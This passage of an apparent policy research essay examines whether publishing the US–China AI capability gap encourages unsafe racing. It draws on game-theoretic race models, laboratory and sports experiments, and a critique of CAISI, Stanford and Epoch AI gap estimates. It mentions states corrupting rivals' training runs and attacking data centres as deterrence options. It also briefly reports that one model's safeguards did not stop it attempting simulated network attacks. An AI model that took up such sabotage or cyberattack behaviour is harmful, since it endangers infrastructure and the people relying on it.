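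Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a wide gap threatens the weaker state's survival whether or not its rival keeps control of the far more powerful AI, so "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The weaker state would start with espionage and could move on to secretly corrupting a model's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that the leader could protect itself, because burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

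*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that this may be the default outcome. It notes that the threat of a response might alone deter countries from provocative projects.

The plan requires each side to see what the other is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it can:

1. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed far less infrastructure than they expected.
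2. A breakthrough could happen faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and governments can respond.
3. Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working at once.
4. Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology, and could itself start a confrontation.

An observer could therefore mistake a national cloud computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real superintelligence project until it was too late. Each side would know that the other might attack by mistake, so both would have a reason to strike early. The leader would also want to hide its progress to avoid an attack, which would make the evidence least reliable when observers most needed it.

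*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, raises the more basic objection that the threat to attack is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The paper adds that no level of progress is an obvious point at which to attack. This objection is strongest against missile strikes. Corrupting one training run requires much less force, though it also does less to stop a country with many projects.

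Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the problem and propose inspections, so that states do not have to rely on spying to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Published test scores would be a weak substitute for inspections, because they cover only finished models. There is some risk that governments would use them anyway, because there is no agreed threshold for an attack and a widely reported gap is one of the few numbers both sides can see.

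### Why close rivals might deploy early

In some models, close rivals are still the main danger, including one model in which both sides fully understand the risk. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China would speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, when both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe.

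In the simplest version, the first to deploy wins a prize worth V and pays a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each side D. Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D, since the loser gets nothing from the prize but suffers the same disaster. The disaster appears in both expressions and cancels out, so a state prefers to go first as soon as

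V > I/π,

no matter how terrible the disaster would be. To be worth doing for its own sake, deployment would need

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. With I = 1, D = 40 and π = 0.8, the region runs from 1.25 to 11.25. At a prize of 5, deploying first is worth −5 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −8.

If neither side deploys, both get 0, which is better than either outcome. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would have no reason to deploy at a prize of 5. The risk of disaster drops out of a state's decision only if it expects its rival to deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Deployment is therefore less inevitable than the result suggests, and the situation is closer to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests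 that shared risks could even create the conditions for cooperation.

The danger in this example comes mostly from fear that the rival is about to act, and it can arise with little enmity. Compared with winning safely itself, a state is 4 units worse off if its rival wins safely and 45 units worse off if it deploys and causes a disaster. On the scale of the race models, that is an enmity of only about 0.09.

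Tan adds that a state is even more eager to go first if it believes it would handle the technology more safely than its rival. A worse potential disaster then makes the state more eager still, whereas without that belief it has no effect. In the example, a state that thought its own AI was 2.5 percentage points more likely to be safe would prefer to go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

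### Whether a lead buys time for safety

If close rivals deploy early because each fears the other, a wide lead should let the leader slow down. Tan argues this but does not derive it from the model. A leader with reliable proof that its rival could not deploy for a long time could ignore the threat and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself.

Tan assumes that the chance of disaster falls steadily with safety research, as e^(−λt), where e is here the mathematical constant, t is time and λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that four years of research have reduced the risk to 20 per cent. Another eight months, the lead that CAISI estimates, would reduce it to about 15 per cent, while reaching 5 per cent would take almost three and a half more years. On these invented but reasonable numbers, a lead of that size would reduce the risk significantly but would not make the technology safe.

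The leader also has to choose to use its lead for safety. In the worked case from Stafford and colleagues, the leader waits for full mastery at an enmity of 0.15 but not at 0.5. Waiting gives the laggard about an even chance of catching up first, which would put the leader in a close race it might lose. At the higher enmity, the leader therefore deploys while it is ahead, though it still uses some of its advantage for safety by choosing the cautious version.

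Safety research can also encourage deployment. In another example from the same paper, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states wait if their most powerful versions have more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and both deploy them at every stage of the race if the chance is below about 17 per cent. A leader that used its lead to cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though cutting it further would reduce the risk.

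Finally, a lead is less useful near the end of a race. When a laggard sees that its rival is about to succeed, Tan expects the laggard to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to attack. A leader that paused at that point to run more tests would give the laggard more time to do either.

Regardless of how companies have used their leads so far, the argument that a lead improves safety is most convincing when the end of the race is far off, the lead is likely to last, and the rival doesn't see losing as a catastrophe. A published gap measures the size of the lead but none of these three conditions.

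### Gap size and enmity together

The models' predictions differ most when enmity is high. "Wide" in the table means the laggard is clearly behind. The outcome then depends on whether the laggard could still win by taking risks. A country whose best AI models are only months behind probably could, if the technology were close to giving anyone a decisive advantage.

| | Low enmity | High enmity |
|---|---|---|
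| **Narrow gap** | Usually safe. For Armstrong and colleagues, even a small lead allows full safety if it is at least as large as enmity. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, both sides wait if enmity is very low. Tan is the exception: rivals who expect each other to deploy may still rush. | Very dangerous for Armstrong and colleagues, because the leader must give up safety to stay ahead. Less dangerous than a wide gap for Stafford and colleagues, if the laggard is capable. |
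| **Wide gap** | Safest. The laggard waits in the model of Stafford and colleagues, and may drop out in that of Stafford and Trager if ordinary discoveries pay little. | Safe for Armstrong and colleagues, because the laggard cannot win. Very dangerous for Stafford and colleagues if the laggard is capable, because it gambles. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, or restraint by a leader who fears it. |

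## How people behave when they can see who is ahead

The race models assume that each side works out its best choice exactly. Experiments and studies of sports records and online contests show how people actually compete for a prize, though few of them varied how much the competitors could see.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to the race models. People recruited online were paired to play rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

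The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Losers could not suffer a setback.

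The table shows what these rules imply for a nine-round race and how often the 338 participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Cap on risk | Average points each if both always play Safe | Average points each if both always play Unsafe | Average points for one Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
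| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a player with even the smallest lead was certain to win, so a single Unsafe move could raise a player's share of the prize from half to all. Racing did no harm when the cap was 10 per cent, since two reckless players earned slightly more than two careful ones. With a cap of 90 per cent, two reckless players could expect to lose almost everything, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

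Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to be safer with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, and a separate gambling task to predict who would choose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent cap after seeing the first results, and players took significantly more risks under it.

The other findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest is that players tended to follow each other. A player who had just chosen Safe was more likely to switch to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The coefficient is about 0.6, which would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. The evidence is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient is then 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual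 threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one specification, a player who was a step ahead after both had chosen Safe was less likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower an even chance to about 43 per cent. When the model leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler models that average over these situations also give a small positive coefficient.

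The results are hard to interpret partly because a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so someone in the habit of choosing Unsafe would tend both to lead and to keep choosing it. Players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning gained 1.4 points from every Unsafe move at no risk. Losers have no such protection in the race models.

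The experiment's most important limitation for the question of publicity is that players could always see who was ahead. After every round, both players saw each other's last move, progress, earnings and risk. The experiment can therefore show how being ahead or behind affects people, but not how they are affected by having their positions published.

Players also had more information than a national AI gap would give them. An opponent who had just advanced 1.5 steps must have chosen Unsafe, so players could infer each other's choices from their progress. That may have helped some pairs to stay careful. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that, with a cap of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other's moves. Copying requires knowing what the other player did. A government that reads that its rival has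 gained two months does not learn whether the rival skipped tests, bought more chips or found a better algorithm.

### Weightlifters and their rank

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professionals competing for much larger rewards. Their data cover 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. A weightlifter has six attempts and must announce each weight before trying it. A heavier weight counts for more if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so the announcements show how much risk athletes meant to take, whether or not they completed the lift.

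Athletes took more risk when they were just behind the leaders. In sixth place they announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. Without correcting for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, the estimated difference is about 0.9 kg. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about one percentage point, so the added risk in sixth place was modest. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and below 17th place athletes took no more risk than the leader.

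Distance mattered as well as rank, and athletes took more risk when they had something to gain and little to lose. When the rival just above was close and the one just below was far away, athletes announced weights 1.2 kg heavier than when both were close. In the opposite situation, they announced weights 1.2 kg lighter.

These results fit the view that a laggard gambles when it is close and gives up when it is far behind. They show no sign of laggards becoming reckless when far behind, as they can in the model of Stafford and colleagues. But in that model, a distant laggard gambles only if losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. Coming 20th in a weightlifting competition is hardly that bad, and a failed lift doesn't harm the other athletes.

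Athletes were also at least 10 per cent more likely to lift a given weight when they were sixth than when they were first, and Genakos and Pagliero think pressure best explains this. They refer to the effects of "disclosing information on relative ranking", but a board displayed the attempts and results at every competition. The study, like the AI race experiment, therefore compared people at different ranks without varying whether the ranks were disclosed.

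### Hiding and showing the leaderboard

In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) varied what competitors could see. They paired 96 students in contests of ten periods. In each period a student could pay $1 for a random draw, representing an innovation of uncertain quality, and the best draw at the end won $10. Each student played eight contests seeing only their own scores and eight also seeing the best score so far. The two conditions closely resemble private and public information in the race models.

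The leaderboard slowed the competition, reducing the average number of draws in a contest from 8.50 to 7.54. In a second experiment, 172 other students competed in groups of four for $30, and the average fell from 18.83 to 14.93. Leaders eased off once they knew they were ahead, while followers did not. In the final period of the two-player contests, when the best score was 15 or lower, leaders paid for another draw 20 per cent of the time and followers 63 per cent of the time.

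This is evidence that visibility can reduce racing, but the experiment didn't test whether visibility affects cutting safety, because extra draws put nobody at risk. The result also depends on the deadline, because a follower facing a high score with two periods left has little chance of catching up. Hudja and colleagues calculate that in a long enough contest the leaderboard would lead to more draws. AI development has no fixed end date, so it may resemble the long contest more than the one they ran.

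Leaderboards seem to increase effort on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. For *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) recruited 220 students for 44 ten-day contests of five people each, with a $50 gift card as the prize. They gave a random half of the contests a public leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about eight in the others. The best score was also 0.057 higher, against an overall average of 0.192.

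Rank is not the only explanation for this striking difference. Students without a leaderboard got no feedback, so they could not tell whether their work was improving.

Lemus and Marshall fitted a statistical model to 57 large Kaggle contests, with an average prize of about $30,000 and almost 900 teams in each, and simulated what would have happened if competitors had seen only their own scores. In the simulation, submissions fell by about 21 per cent, mostly because the stronger competitors stopped sooner. The best score fell by 1.7 per cent on average, although it rose in about a fifth of the contests.

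Records of the real contests show a similar pattern. When someone suddenly raised the top score, most teams made about 4 per cent fewer submissions in the following period, but the teams that went on to finish in the top ten made about 5 per cent more. Part of this difference could arise because teams that keep submitting are more likely to finish in the top ten.

A leaderboard thus seems to discourage those who can no longer win and, at least in long contests, motivate those who still can. With a lag of several months, China's best developers probably resemble the top ten more than the teams that gave up. If so, publishing a gap of that size is more likely to make them speed up than drop out, though they might do so by working harder rather than by testing less.

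### What laggards learn from a rival's progress

Results from laboratory patent races are less consistent. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a theory by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in which two firms invest to move through the stages of a project. Under the theory, the leader should invest more than the follower, and the race should become almost a monopoly when the gap is wide. Neither happened. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the theory predicted. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players invested the most, then leaders, then followers. This fits the idea that close races are the most intense, but the two experiments differ on whether followers invest as much as leaders.

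Followers may respond differently to news of a rival's progress because it can mean two things. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models a race to complete a project that may turn out to be impossible. A rival's progress suggests the project can be done, which encourages everyone, but it also shows laggards that they are behind.

Suppose that a laggard would have to spend 25 to stay in a race for a prize of 100. It gives the project a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and itself a 40 per cent chance of winning if it is. Staying is then worth 20 on average, so it would drop out. Now it learns that its rival has passed the hardest stage. The project is certainly possible, but the laggard's chance of winning has fallen to 30 per cent. Staying is worth 30, and the news keeps it in the race. If its chance had fallen to 20 per cent, it would still drop out.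 (The numbers are invented, but the two effects are those in the model.)

Bimpikis and colleagues conclude that an organiser who wants an innovation should choose carefully what to disclose and when, and can use intermediate prizes to release the information. A safety advocate has the opposite aims, so a disclosure policy that helps an innovation contest by keeping every competitor working as hard as possible could be a bad one for a dangerous technology.

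In AI, rivals usually get the encouraging news, that a leading model is possible, when a company releases one, whether or not anyone publishes a gap estimate. They then mainly learn from the estimate how far behind they are. Because publishers cannot control when the encouraging news comes out, they have less influence over the race than the organiser in the theoretical model.

### What wargames can add

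None of these competitors could negotiate with, threaten or sabotage a rival. Wargames about AI, such as Intelligence Rising and RAND's Breakwater, belong to a tradition that allows such moves. Participants in these kinds of games play officials or executives and respond to events. They may come up with responses that nobody wrote into a formal model, such as offering a laggard access to technology in return for inspections. Observers can also hear how participants justify their choices, and whether anyone mentions the size of the gap when arguing for a shorter test.

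A wargame is much weaker evidence of how likely a response is. Organisers usually run a game a limited number of times, with different groups and often with changes to the scenario. They also decide how much a lead is worth. If the rules let the first country to build a powerful AI dominate the others, players may race just because the rules reward it. Participants also know that a disaster in the game will hurt nobody, so they may take risks to keep the game interesting.

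To test whether a published gap estimate changes how people behave in a wargame, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times and give the estimate to a randomly chosen half of the groups. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether a group that saw a narrow gap and raced would have raced anyway.

### From individuals to states and companies

People in an experiment decide alone and within minutes, while decisions at an AI company can involve safety staff, lawyers and investors, and those in a government can involve ministries with different aims. Hudja and colleagues list group decisions among the questions their experiment leaves open. Even the Kaggle contests were mostly between individuals, since the average team had 1.1 members. Organisations might be steadier than individuals because more people have to agree. But they might be less steady if the people who gain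 from alarm are the ones who report the gap, as in the Air Force's forecasts of Soviet missiles.

Behaviour driven by incentives should carry over from individuals to organisations better than behaviour driven by nerves. If second place is worth much less than first, a competitor close behind gains from a gamble, whether it is a person or a company. The weightlifting results offer some support for this, because coaches rather than the lifters typically chose the weights. There is less reason to expect a ministry to struggle under pressure as an athlete might.

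However, states face different incentives, which limits the comparison. A reckless state could harm its rival and everyone else, while a reckless player in the AI race experiment risked only their own £2 prize. States also have to keep dealing with each other, and they can make treaties. The competitors in all of these studies saw accurate scores, while governments see disputed estimates.

The laboratory results make it plausible that close rivals speed up and that unsafe conduct spreads when others can see it, but they don't show how large these effects would be in the AI industry. For example, we cannot use them to estimate how many weeks of testing a company would give up after reading that its lead had shrunk from eight months to five.

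### The missing experiment

No study described here both lets competitors make a choice about safety and varies what they know about the gap. A researcher could do both by running the same race in three versions, with competitors' positions shown accurately, hidden, or shown with error.

The game of Fernández Domingos and Han would be a good starting point, with some changes. Progress would need to depend partly on luck. Choosing Safe might advance a player by one step on average and choosing Unsafe by 1.5, with enough variation that players couldn't work out an opponent's choice from the opponent's position. The opponent's moves would stay hidden in every version. A setback would have to hurt both players, as a disaster does in the race models.

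- In the hidden version, each player would see only their own progress.
- In the shown version, both would see the exact positions of both players, and each would know that the other could see them.
- In the version with error, both would see an estimate of the gap and know how far off such estimates usually are.

In the version with error, which imitates real gap figures, a computer would choose the error at random, so some pairs would be equally far apart but see different figures. Comparing those pairs would separate the effect of the published number from the effect of the habits that put one player ahead. The existing evidence on position mixes the two, and this comparison would remove that main weakness.

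The researcher could also ask players to guess the true gap before each move and pay them for accuracy. The guesses in the hidden version would show whether people overestimate their rivals when they have no figures, which is an assumption behind the case for measurement.

Further versions could test how decisiveness matters by letting the player who is behind win some of the time. Another could show both players the gap without telling either that the other had seen it. Comparing this with the version where both are told would separate the effect of knowing the gap from the effect of knowing that the rival knows it too.

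Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare used a similar comparison to study effort in contests. Players learned nothing about their opponent's progress, learned of it immediately, or learned of it at a time announced beforehand. The delayed version would also suit a safety experiment, because evaluators could publish gap estimates on a fixed schedule instead of after every major release.

The cost would be small. In the existing experiment, raising the cap on risk from 10 to 60 per cent coincided with an eight-percentage-point fall in Unsafe choices, about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size between two versions, a researcher would need about 70 to 135 pairs in each, depending on how alike the two members of a pair behave. Three versions would take roughly 400 to 800 people, and paying each of them the original maximum of £7 would cost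 less than £6,000. Repeating the new experiment with small teams of officials or AI company staff would be harder to arrange, but it would test whether groups with professional experience react to a gap as online volunteers do.

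## How accurate the published figures for the US–China gap are

In spring 2026, published estimates of how far China's AI trails America's ranged from almost no gap to about eight months. Measurement can calm rivals only if the figures are roughly right and both sides believe them.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most of the benchmarks are public, so developers may have trained their models on the answers, deliberately or not. CAISI therefore included two that developers should not have seen. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation shows to only a few outsiders.

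CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then exp(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5).

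That ratio implies a wider gap in success rates on some tasks than on others. If GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, DeepSeek has about a 7 per cent chance, but if GPT-5.5 has a 99 per cent chance, DeepSeek has an 89 per cent chance.

CAISI measured the gap in months by estimating when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also found a lag of roughly eight months when it fitted trend lines to a larger set of results, covering 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

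Sampling error makes little difference to this figure, and much less than the choice of benchmarks does. CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. American models gained about 460 points in the nearly nine months between GPT-5 and CAISI's report, or about 50 a month, so 28 points equals roughly two weeks of progress.

### Four estimates from one spring

Three other estimates were available at about the same time, from DeepSeek's own technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI.

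| Source | Estimated Chinese lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public, that CAISI ran itself |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, as CAISI reads its scores | About 2 months | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported |
| Stanford HAI | 2.7 per cent | People's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, March 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | An index that combines many benchmarks, since 2023 |

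CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, which look about level with those of GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek itself never claimed to be that close. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", and reports that in the company's internal tests of AI agents the model came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old. DeepSeek's own estimate therefore lies between the two estimates that CAISI contrasts.

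CAISI's results support either figure, depending on which benchmarks one counts. On six of the nine, covering mathematics, science and the public software test, DeepSeek averaged 88 per cent. That matched Opus 4.6, a two-month-old American model, which averaged 87, while GPT-5.5 averaged 92. On the other three, which are the hacking challenges, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, DeepSeek averaged 41 per cent, Opus 4.6 averaged 56 and GPT-5.5 averaged 76. Those three make up half the total weight, because CAISI weights each domain equally and the hacking challenges and abstract puzzles are each the only benchmark in their domain.

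There is a good reason to give them that much, because on several of the six benchmarks models score so high that the test can barely separate them. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored between 90 and 93 per cent on the three mathematics benchmarks. Such tests cannot distinguish a lag of two months from one of eight. But a single ability score also hides a model's strengths in particular areas. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 tied at 96 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, which is hard to reconcile with a twelvefold difference in the odds of success on every task.

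### Percentages, points and months

Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Stanford HAI recorded ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's rating. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

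The percentage gap means very little, because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing which answers people prefer. The same calculation on CAISI's scores would put GPT-5.5 ahead of DeepSeek by 57.5 per cent. A gap of 2.7 per cent therefore does not mean that China has covered 97.3 per cent of the distance to the US.

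Stanford's wording is also inconsistent. The gap between the two countries was 0.4 per cent in February 2025 and had grown more than sixfold by the time the AI Index called it "effectively closed". Yet the same chapter describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as having "reopened" after it rose from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent. A reader would not guess from "effectively closed" that the US–China gap had recently widened, though the description is fair compared with 2023, when the American lead was large. Stanford HAI also warns that a model's high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site, and that up to 42 per cent of the questions in one widely used benchmark are invalid.

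Epoch AI's method is closer to CAISI's, and its seven-month average gives some support to CAISI's figure. At the end of 2025, the best American model in Epoch AI's data scored 154.0 on its index, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 8.7-point gap is about seven and a half months of progress. The uncertainty is large, however, because the plausible range for Qwen3-Max's score, 139.8 to 153.2, spans almost a year of progress.

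Even with exact scores, the lag would depend on how one measures it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored above OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, but below o1, then one month old. The lag is four months if measured from the release of the last American model R1 had overtaken, but one month if measured from the release of the first it had not.

The size of the gap can also depend on whether it is measured in points or months. Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026, although 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. A new American model that scores far above its predecessors widens the gap in points immediately, but the gap in months grows only as time passes.

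### The figures through the rest of 2026

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of the gap as 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October the estimate was about 3 per cent. These percentages do not translate into time any better than Stanford's, so the fall since May does not show that China closed two-thirds of the remaining distance in a few months.

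Estimates of the gap disagree most widely about Kimi K3, which was released in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post, calculates the gap in several ways. Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, using early results. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding tasks, which Kimi K3 does well. The announcement from Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, covered 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested agents or vision and none tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but beat Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, on only 12.

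Those estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. scaling01 also estimated how long China would need to match Claude Mythos Preview, the best American model at the time, and got about nine months from that model's launch. A leader planning a pause for testing would need to know the forward-looking gap, but it is a forecast, and the published figures rarely include it.

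A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI reported results for cyber skills, one of the areas that Moonshot had left out. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, with 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The tests were preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on the second one. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap may therefore be much smaller than the measured one for somebody choosing a publicly available model to attack a company.

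The autumn figures were just as mixed. DeepSeek released a relatively cheap model in September, before Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to 3 per cent. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reported that the model matched closed frontier models on the "vast majority" of benchmarks, but acknowledged that it trailed them on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge and on work with images. In October, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 at 158, a difference of about four months at the usual rate of progress.

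In September, ABC News carried an Associated Press story headlined "China closes the technology gap with the US". In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, listed their "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses were adopting them. A week later, on 27 November, Ahmed wrote in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-developing domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The committee's and Ahmed's descriptions could both be accurate, since a model can be good enough for most customers and still be nine months behind on the hardest tasks.

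### What no public figure covers

Every estimate above compares models that people outside the company can use. Developers finish their models before then, sometimes long before. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, although perhaps not to the final version. Anthropic launched it on 7 April as part of a project called Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated score, came out in June. Counting from staff access instead of Fable 5's release would therefore have made the gap up to three and a half months longer, if Chinese developers had released their own models immediately.

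Governments can add to the delay. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* reports that US officials, worried about hackers, held up the public release of the latest American models by several weeks. A gap based on release dates appears to shrink when the leading country delays a model for testing, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants the figure to encourage safety. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and no public source shows how much better those are than the released ones.

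The figures also leave out computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China as having a "large and growing deficit in computing power". After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it did not have enough computing power, according to a news report summarised by UDLAP, a Mexican university. However, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. A country with fewer chips but cheaper models may be able to do more than its chip count suggests.

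Military use is the hardest part of the gap to see. Chan, who testified at a House hearing on China in April 2026, said that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, but a benchmark score does not show whether they have succeeded. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has one annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another that is classified. Officials who can read the classified annex may see the gap differently from the public, as Eisenhower did during the missile gap.

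### Objections to CAISI's method

Critics object to both the source of CAISI's figure and the method behind it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. The two trends are less contradictory than they look, because if progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points. At Epoch AI's older rate of 6 points a year, a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points, and at the current rate it equals about 8.

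In a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter noted that the American lead was largest on benchmarks that CAISI had built itself. The commenter thought this probably showed that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but added that a Chinese-led evaluation might reach the opposite conclusion. The suspicion that CAISI's tests favour American models fits PortBench, which outsiders cannot run, better than it fits the other two decisive tests. CAISI took its hacking challenges from a university's training platform, and an independent foundation owns the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent.

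CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. Fixing the tests in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping some after seeing the scores, but the evaluator can still choose tests on which it expects one side to do badly. CAISI had tested several Chinese models by May 2026, so it could have formed such expectations.

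CAISI's three evaluations also can't be compared directly to judge whether China is catching up, because the tests have changed. NIST reported that CAISI used 19 benchmarks in September 2025. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that December used eight, in four domains, and gave no lag in months. Those domains did not include abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, although it was reasonable to add it later.

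Keeping test tasks secret makes the figure more accurate, because developers cannot train on them, but less believable, because the other side cannot check them. Publishing the tasks would let Chinese researchers repeat the evaluation, but would also put the tasks into the training data of the next generation of models.

### Whether each side believes the other's measures

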